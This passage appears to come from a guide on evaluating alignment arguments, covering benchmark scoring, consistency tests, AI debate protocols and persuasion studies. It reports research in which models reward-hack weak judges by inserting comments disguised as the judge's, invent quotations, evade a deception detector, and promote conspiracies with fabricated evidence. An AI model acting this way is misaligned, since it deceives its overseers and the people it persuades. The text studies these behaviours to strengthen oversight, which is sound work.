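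Models have improved since then. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which, for example, an agent faces copies of itself or a reliable prediction of its own behavior.

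A score of 0 on the index is what random guessing would achieve. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA, so the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 (95% confidence interval: 71.5 to 75.7). Its developer, Anthropic, collaborated on the index. The top scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. DTBench is already nearly saturated, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of its questions correctly, so the remaining room for improvement is mostly in judging arguments and staying consistent.

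A high LMCA score doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings are right in absolute terms. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Suppose experts rate three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but a reviewer who considers only critiques rated 0.5 or higher would consider all three using the model's ratings and only one using the experts'. Before applying a cut-off to a model's ratings, a developer should compare some of them with experts' ratings, or train the model on expert ratings, as the researchers did with the Qwen judge described earlier.

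### Catching a model in a contradiction

Judging a model by expert ratings requires experts. A consistency test doesn't, because some combinations of answers can't all be right. For instance, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Let A be "the penalty makes today's model honest" and B be "the penalty will make the next system honest". A reviewer asks one copy of a model for the probability of A and gets 60%, then asks another copy for the probability that A and B are both true and gets 70%. These answers contradict each other because A is true whenever both are true. At least one of them must be off by 5 points or more. This mistake is easy to make because detail that fills out a story can make a claim sound more plausible while making it less likely.

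ACCoRD contains close to 14,000 model-written constraints of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked themselves. They consider inconsistent answers to a set of questions a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning on those questions by default. So a reviewer could ask a model about a memo's premises, separately and in combination, before relying on its scores for that memo. Passing such a test proves little, because a model that answers 50% to everything would satisfy the constraint above, and a model can also be consistently wrong.

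### Scoring a whole alignment argument

LMCA's rubric is for critiques, but a reviewer can adapt it to a whole argument by looking for the best critique of each part. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system for answering philosophical questions, which uses a suitable format. As Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us (guest post)*, describes it, each argument on record has its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can face objections of its own. The record also distinguishes improvements from what an author actually argued. This is the builders' account of a prototype and doesn't show that the system's answers are any good, but a human reviewer can use the same format:

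1. Write down the conclusion and each premise in a sentence. Add whatever the argument needs but doesn't state, including the claims that connect one step to the next, and mark these as additions.
2. Score the centrality of each claim by asking how much of the argument would be lost if it were false. If either of two claims would be enough, the argument may survive losing one but not both, so score them together as well.
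3. Write the best objection to each claim, score its strength, and multiply by the centrality.
4. If a claim or step is impossible to follow, say so and leave its strength blank.

For the detector memo, the result might look like this (the scores and the details in the objections are invented):

| Claim | Centrality | Best objection | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector recognizes deception | 1 | The lies it trained on may differ from the deception that developers fear | 0.4 | 0.4 |
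| It rarely raises false alarms | 0.2 | The author tested only short answers, and long ones set it off | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| The penalty reduced lies on the honesty test | 0.8 | The memo reports a single training run | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Scrambling the representation would damage other abilities | 1 | The model might relearn those abilities in another form | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Evasion requires scrambling it (added) | 1 | A slight shift while lying could stay below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
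| The results will hold for the next system (added) | 1 | A more capable model may find other ways to evade | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The objection about false alarms is the strongest, but it does little damage because the memo hardly depends on the claim it attacks. The most damaging objection attacks a claim that the memo never states. A reviewer who scored only the stated premises would miss this gap, since the objections barely weaken the memo's stated premise about scrambling. This most damaging objection gets 0.6 rather than 1 because nobody has shown that the slight shift is easy to learn. An experiment on small models could raise or lower that score substantially.

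The largest product sets a minimum for the total damage, because if one objection removes 60% of the argument's force, further objections can't restore it. Multiplying together the fractions that survive each objection is justified only if every claim is necessary and the reviewer scored each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The result also depends heavily on how finely the reviewer divides the argument. Ten claims that each keep 80% of their force would leave 0.8^10, or 11%, while three would leave 51%.

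Refuting an argument removes its support for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The reviewer in the earlier example gave the memo's conclusion 20% before reading and 60% afterwards. If the memo keeps at most 40% of its force, it justifies at most about 16 points of that 40-point increase, which would put the conclusion at no more than about 36%. The limit from the crux list was lower, at about 25%.

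Two of the rubric's rules need to change for this use. When a position is ambiguous, LMCA's raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, which favors the position. A reviewer deciding whether to rely on an alignment argument should instead choose the plausible reading on which the argument does worst. The raters also check empirical claims only when that is easy, and otherwise use their best guess. That is reasonable for rating a philosophical critique, but a developer can rerun the detector and should do so before relying on the 96% figure.

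The rubric should also keep the rule that a critique exposing a loophole in a proposed method counts in full, even when a small change would close the loophole. An author who answers the objection about slight shifts by proposing a second detector has proposed a different method, which needs its own argument.

Blank scores stop a reviewer from giving a middling 0.5 to something they didn't understand. When a human rater gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, Cooper and colleagues ignore all its other scores except the overall one, because the ignored scores are unlikely to mean much. In a review, a blank next to a claim with centrality 1 means the argument can't be accepted yet, however good the rest is. The reviewer should also record why they didn't understand the claim. If the text is vague, its author has to restate the claim, but if the reviewer lacks the background, another specialist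 may be able to score it. Some arguments are so long or tangled that nobody can check them, a problem that also affects debates between models.

Reviewers can also fill a gap in an argument without noticing. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to say whether a vague critique that pointed towards a good objection had actually made it. Models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then explained it in a way that showed they hadn't understood it. A reviewer can guard against this by copying out the sentence that makes each claim. If no such sentence exists, the claim belongs among the reviewer's additions.

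## Getting the strongest counterargument from an independent model

A reviewer filling in the rubric has to write the best objection to each claim, but may not think of it. A reviewer of the detector memo, for example, might never consider the slight shift. With this safeguard, a model that had no part in writing the argument makes the strongest case against it, and the author can then reply.

### How to run the exchange

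A coordinator who isn't judging the argument does the following:

1. Choose a critic from a different developer than the one behind the author model. Try it on arguments with planted flaws first, and check that it finds more of them than the judge does alone.
2. Give the critic the argument without the author's name and without any hint of what the judge thinks.
3. Ask the critic how likely the conclusion is to be true. Don't show the judge the answer before the verdict.
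4. Ask for the best case against the conclusion. For each objection, the critic has to quote the sentence it attacks or state the missing premise, explain why the claim is doubtful, and name a finding that would settle the matter.
5. Have the author summarize the argument at the same length as the critic's case, then let each side answer the other once. Both write at the same time, within the same word limit.
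6. Give the exchange to at least two judges, one of whom reads the author's side first and the other the critic's. A model can judge both orders in separate sessions.
7. Ask the judges to check each objection, score it with the rubric, and record a verdict before they talk to each other.

For the detector memo, the critic might object that a slight shift could evade the detector. The author might answer that the developer could retrain the detector every week. The critic might reply that retraining needs examples of the lies the detector missed, which nobody would have. The judge still wouldn't know whether the slight shift is hard to learn, but would know that the memo's argument assumes it is and that the author, when asked, had no evidence for this.

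The critic's opening case is a steelman, the strongest version of the view that the memo is wrong. The replies turn the exchange into a debate. Without a critic, it would be consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and the judge decides.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Early tests used difficult comprehension questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for right and wrong answers in one or two short turns, but these arguments didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy.

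Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the whole story while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debates between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models could also help judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges did better than model judges under every protocol. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves and found that this also made judges more accurate.

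Consultancy was sometimes easy to beat. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, one early model judge accepted the lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, such a judge is right only half the time. The 2024 training study therefore used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, and debate still did better than consultancy.

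Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat consultancy by a smaller margin than in the hidden-text experiments, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters showing passages to a judge who couldn't see the story. A judge of the detector memo already has the text and needs an idea they haven't thought of, so the hidden-text results are weak evidence that debate would help. Those results are more relevant if the critic can see material that the judge can't, such as training records.

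### The October 2026 study of human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged one exchange. The judges were not experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

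| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy substantially, from 41% to 57.6%, but a debate that left everyone guessing would also have raised it, to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which gives the final score a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The consultancy figures are consistent with 80 judges, and the difference between the two final scores could be anywhere from about 6 points in favor of consultancy to 24 points in favor of debate. The study shows that debate improved the judges' answers, but it is much less clear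 how accurate debate made them or how far it beats consultancy.

In the third row, judges answered a different question about the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy was close to that of judges who answered the debated question, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over. But that accuracy wasn't significantly above chance, and the figures from before and after the debate come from different questions.

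The voting results come from regrouping judges who had already taken part, not from a separate experiment. Still, they suggest that collecting several independent verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones is an easy improvement. In the pooled sample, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help groups of people, who had 63.0% correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

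The effect of debate on model judges varied by model. Without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Training had probably already given many of these models the relevant facts, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, debate also left model judges at about chance.

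Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. Deciding whether supersonic airliners once flew also takes much less reasoning than deciding whether a detector will still work on a future model, so we can't assume gains of the same size for alignment arguments.

### When a strong objection misleads a judge who was right

A good critic can write a persuasive case even against a sound argument. Giving both sides equal space may then make the evidence look evenly balanced when it isn't, a problem known as false balance.

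Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how often this happens. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, and had them judge factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI systems were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could ask them questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. (They also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.)

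Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all their debates. Among those who were right to begin with, about 13% switched after a debate, compared with about 36% after consultancy. The harm was greatest when a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had been right. Only 49% of those judges still had the right answer at the end, and 40% of those with mainstream views did.

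This is a good reason to give a reviewer a reply along with the critic's case. A reviewer who has correctly accepted a sound memo and then reads only a polished attack on it is in much the same position as those judges. The reply reduces the danger, but losing about one in eight correct verdicts is still a lot.

Reviewers can also allow for how easily the critic produces objections. Suppose, using invented figures, that the critic finds an objection the judge can't immediately answer in 80% of unsound arguments and 60% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio for soundness is then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. A judge who thought the argument 50% likely to be sound should go down to 43%, and one who drops to 20% because the objection was impressive has overreacted. To estimate these rates, the coordinator has to run the critic on sound arguments as well as on ones with planted flaws. If the judge can confirm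 that the objection is correct, it deserves far more weight, because the judge is then relying on the objection itself rather than on the fact that the critic found one.

### Steelman, debate or human critic

Replies after the first critique may add little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. Leaving out the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

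In the pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. That raises the likelihood ratio, so these judges did not just become more sceptical of all solutions.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did much less checking once they had a critique, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test beforehand with planted flaws.

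*When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post, describes a study in which the critic was free to agree with the solution. A reader complained in the comments that this was only a more elaborate way of grading, not adversarial debate, and the researchers conceded that their format isn't adversarial. The study therefore supports asking a second model for its honest assessment, but provides less evidence about ordering it to attack.

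A critic's belief in its own case does seem to matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had them debate both sides. The models won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. The more persuasive arguments were evidently not always the better ones, although models judged both persuasiveness and quality.

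When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that matched the judge's supposed personality rather than the one they had favored before. Step 2 therefore hides the judge's opinion from the critic.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that, in groups of people, members who truly disagreed prompted more and better solutions than members who only played the part of a dissenter. If the same is true of models, it would be better to find a critic that already disagrees than to assign one to disagree. The coordinator could ask models from several developers how likely the memo's conclusion is to be true, then choose the one that gives the lowest probability as the critic. That low probability shouldn't count as evidence against the conclusion, because the coordinator selected for it, but the model's objections can be checked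 like any others.

None of these studies compared a human critic with a model critic. In 2023, human debaters helped judges and GPT-4 did not, but models have become much better at arguing since then. The best remaining reason to use a human critic is that a specialist's blind spots may differ from those of the model that wrote the argument. But human critics are slow and expensive, so a reviewer could save them for arguments on which a developer is about to base a major decision. For most arguments, the reviewer could start with one critique and one reply, and add rounds if the judge can't tell whether the reply succeeds.

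### How independent another developer's model is

Choosing a critic from another developer only helps if the two models miss different things, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

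Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can add. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible panels of three drawn from five leading judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time by majority vote. The two extra votes changed almost nothing because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Models that debated before voting were slightly less accurate than their strongest member.

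Models can become more alike when they debate each other. According to the mathematical analysis in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), they read increasingly similar material as the rounds go on, so their answers become correlated and the group behaves like a smaller one. This would explain why accuracy often rises in the first rounds and later falls.

Carro and colleagues saw something similar when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate. Judges in the minority were more likely to switch to the majority's view if they were right (26%) than if they were wrong (18%). Requiring a consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. With seven judges based on several different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges were also told to play people from different backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the variety of models or of roles made the difference.

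A coordinator who uses several critics should collect each one's objections before it reads the others'. Independence is also worth measuring on the kind of argument under review, by counting how many of the planted flaws that one critic missed are caught by the next. This test covers only flaws that someone thought to plant, but it can identify critics that catch what the others miss. Such a critic may be the more useful addition even if its overall score is unimpressive.

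### Winning the judge without being right

A critic can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated use of an early framing. The facts of the story stayed the same, but the devices moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

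The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for length, but none was statistically significant. The average effect may also be larger than that of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only texts that had swayed at least one of six model judges. Participants who correctly noticed which side was using a device chose that side less often (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but only 30% noticed.

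Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers used only four stories and kept the same speaking order throughout each one, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap. In the 2025 debates on moral questions, the second speaker had the advantage when it could see the first speaker's latest turn. We can't predict which position will benefit in a given review, so it is safer for both sides to write at the same time and to swap the order between judges.

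One result suggests that judges should check what evidence supports each objection. Of the participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may simply be more inclined to look at physical evidence, but checking takes little effort.

The researchers told these debaters to use rhetorical tricks, but training can produce the same behavior without instruction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge model and never for being correct. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and by about 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

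They then trained the same model to also play a critic that earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half the gap between the original result and that one.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It did so early in training but soon stopped, because it was rewarded for winning.

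When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped with this weaker judge, though the solver also used capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage. This fits the results on single critiques and suggests that further rounds are most useful to judges who can't check the critique themselves.

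Two other projects support the same conclusion. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several texts and keeping the one most likely to win. Having a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critiques most likely to win added little.

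Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate towards claims the judge predictably gets wrong. They suggest that a varied jury might help because its members would make different mistakes. Adding jurors who share the same bias would not help.

These problems are milder when the critic is an ordinary commercial model, because the reviewer hasn't trained it to defeat this particular judge. But commercial models have also learned what pleases human raters, so the word limit is worth keeping, and the coordinator should look up every quotation and remove bold type and capitals before the judge reads the exchange.

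### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In all the cases so far, a critic could at least point to the flaw. Barnes (2020) described a harder case, now known as the obfuscated-arguments problem:

1. Alice, a debater, defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 small steps. Each step looks plausible, and at least one is false.
2. Alice doesn't know which step is false, so questioning her won't reveal it.
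3. Bob, her opponent, has good reason to think the conclusion is false. But he can't find the bad step either, because checking all of them would take far too long.
4. The judge has time to check one step. If Bob picks one at random and only one is false, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it.
5. The step he picks turns out to be fine, and Alice wins.

The judge could instead let Bob win whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, but then Bob could defeat every long argument, including sound ones. Alice may also be sincere, since a long argument can contain an honest mistake that neither side can locate. Thousands of pages of AI-written safety research could easily contain such a mistake.

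*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes debate rules meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a false step among many smaller claims. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The opponent only has to give reasonable probabilities, rather than find the one false step. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the smaller claims don't change the overall answer. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it allows some wrong results. It also assumes that the opponent finds the right response to whatever dishonest strategy it faces, which may be complicated.

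Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved a stronger result for the same class of problems, with simpler rules:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Both sides have agreed on how the answers combine.
2. Bob can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the way they combine.
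4. Alice breaks that claim down in turn, and so on for a fixed number of levels, until a person can judge the last claim directly.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of those by picking a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn her case, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object instead that her case is too sensitive, and she then loses.

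With three levels like this, one run of the debate has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating it about 290 times raises the chance to 99%, and a person judges one small claim per run. Checking everything would mean judging 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 claims.

Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if they use human judgment only to get verdicts. A better method would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

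In a real debate, training also has to produce debaters that follow the honest strategy, and whether it does depends partly on the training goal. A critic trained to minimize its worst-case loss has no reason to learn a good strategy, because in the worst case its opponent is always right and every strategy loses equally. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) includes a proof of this and an example where the debate makes far fewer mistakes if the debaters instead minimize regret, the gap between how they did and how well they could have done.

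The detector memo doesn't meet the theory's assumptions well. Its conclusion needs all its premises, which makes the argument as sensitive as possible for its length. With six premises this is tolerable, because Bob still has at least a 1 in 6 chance of picking a false one. A safety case that needs 1,000 premises to all be true would fail the sensitivity test even if it were sound, so its author would have to find separate lines of evidence that don't all fail if one does.

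The theory also assumes that the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one. The memo's stated premises don't establish its conclusion, because one premise is missing. Bob could pick any of the stated premises and find nothing wrong, so somebody has to notice the gap before the debate starts.

Finally, the proofs assume that the human judge decides the smallest claims correctly. If the debaters kept breaking down the memo, the judge would eventually have to decide whether a result on small models will hold for a much larger one, and splitting that question into parts doesn't make it easy to judge.

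## Testing whether a change of mind survives rebuttal

If the judge reads the critic's exchange with the author in stages and records a belief after each one, instead of giving only a final verdict, the coordinator can see how much of the memo's effect the rebuttal undid. This adds very little work once the critic and the author have written their texts.

### Five measurements

The judge writes down a probability for the conclusion:

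1. before reading anything, which the record of cruxes already supplies;
2. after the argument;
3. after the rebuttal;
4. after the author's reply;
5. four to eight weeks later, without rereading any of the texts.

With each new number, the judge names the claim that moved them. The retained share is the part of the first change that is left after the rebuttal:

retained share = (belief after rebuttal − starting belief) / (belief after argument − starting belief).

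Suppose a new reviewer gives the detector memo's conclusion a 30% chance, goes up to 60% on reading the memo, and drops to 40% when a critic points out that a slight shift could evade the detector. The retained share is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30), or one third. The coordinator can work out the same fraction for the later measurements (the numbers are invented):

| Measurement | Belief | Share of the first change that is left |
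|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 30% | |
| After the argument | 60% | 100% |
| After the rebuttal | 40% | 33% |
| After the author's reply | 45% | 50% |
| Six weeks later | 36% | 20% |

The retained share is negative if the judge ends up below the starting point. It is unreliable when the argument hardly moved the judge. A judge who goes from 30% to 32% after the argument, then to 29% after the rebuttal, has a retained share of −50%, although their belief barely changed. With several judges, it is therefore better to average their beliefs at each stage before calculating the share.

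### What a retained share of one third means

A fall in a judge's confidence from 60% to 40% means very little by itself, because it might be the right response to a real gap or an overreaction to a well-written objection. In the rubric, the objection about slight shifts left the memo with at most 40% of its force, so a judge who agrees with that score should keep at most 40% of the change. Keeping one third of the change is consistent with the score, but keeping 80% would contradict it.

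To use the share as evidence of soundness, a coordinator has to know what it usually is for sound and unsound arguments. Suppose judges keep at least half of their change for 70% of sound arguments and 40% of arguments with planted flaws (again, invented figures). Keeping half or more then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75, and keeping less has a ratio of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. If 30% of all the arguments are sound, a retained share of one third lowers the probability that this one is sound from 30% to about 18%. A tougher critic would lower the shares for both kinds of argument, and one third might then be evidence of soundness. The rates therefore have to be measured with the same critic and similar judges, and none of the research below reports such rates for alignment arguments.

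As in the exchange with the critic, half the judges should read the rebuttal first, so that it doesn't always have the advantage of coming last. If the judges who read the memo first finish at 40% and the others at 52%, the average is 46%, which gives a retained share of 16/30, or 53%, instead of one third. The 12-point gap suggests that the judges are responding to the order as well as to the arguments.

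### Arguing the opposite conclusion

A companion test checks whether the memo's author could have moved readers just as far the other way. The same model writes a second memo, of the same length and from the same evidence, arguing that the penalty will teach the next system to evade the detector. Fresh readers, chosen at random from the same pool, read only this version, because anyone who had read the first memo would treat the second as a rebuttal. If both memos move their readers equally, the change in their views is little evidence of which conclusion is right.

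"Equally" should refer to odds, because readers who start at 30% have more room to go up than down. A rise from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5. Dividing the starting odds by 3.5 gives a probability of 11%, so in odds, a fall of 19 points is as large as a rise of 30.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) effectively ran this test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, and then discussed it with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. When the theories were fact-checked, 91% were rated false and 2% true.

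In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size. Results were similar with ordinary GPT-4o, where belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. Being persuaded was therefore, by itself, almost no evidence about whether the theory was true.

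Very large changes of mind were a little more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the truth, and the later experiments showed the same pattern. But the researchers looked for it only after seeing the first results, and most people who heard the better-supported side did not move that far.

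When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the case against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but the case for it raised belief by only 4.6. This was partly because the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed in 15% of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. GPT-5.2 did this most of the time, even when it was allowed to invent evidence. So a coordinator running the test should require accuracy from both versions and check that the model argued for the side it was given.

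A model can mislead people even with true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, its arguments for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

An unequal result is only weak evidence for the more persuasive side. The model may have been trained on more text favoring that conclusion, or readers may have hoped it was true. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the test also needs about 64 readers per version to reliably detect a 10-point difference, which is more specialists than most developers could spare for one memo. Running the test once for each type of question is more practical and would show how far a given model can push readers in either direction.

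### How long a change of mind lasts

The fifth measurement differs from the third because nobody has to rebut the argument in between. The judge may forget the argument or come across something else relevant to it.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides striking evidence that AI persuasion can last. Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that talked to the model about a neutral topic. When the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not changed significantly from its level right after the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't answer had fully returned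 to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a correction to that dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with samples of 748 and 1,346. Its summary still reports a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The main finding seems to have held up, but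 it is safer not to rely on the exact figures.

Other effects have faded much faster. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of its effect after one month. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, the AI kept 14% of its effect after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders kept 5% of theirs. The models had also raised donations to a charity, but that effect was undetectable about four and a half months later.

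*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook as ways of correcting false beliefs. The tutor had the larger effect at first, but its advantage had shrunk after two months. The conversation may have made the correction easy to take in without changing how people thought about the subject. Alternatively, the effects of all one-off lessons may fade, and the tutor's larger initial effect had more room to shrink. Only the first explanation would make fading a sign of a shallow argument. A coordinator can get some idea of which applies by asking judges, at the fifth measurement, to state the argument's main premise from memory. A judge who still believes the conclusion but can't say why probably remembers only an impression of the argument.

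Slow fading doesn't prove depth either. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, a measure much like the retained share. The ratio was 1.02 after two weeks, but the dialogues had changed people's general willingness to admit they might be wrong, which may last for different reasons than a belief about one claim.

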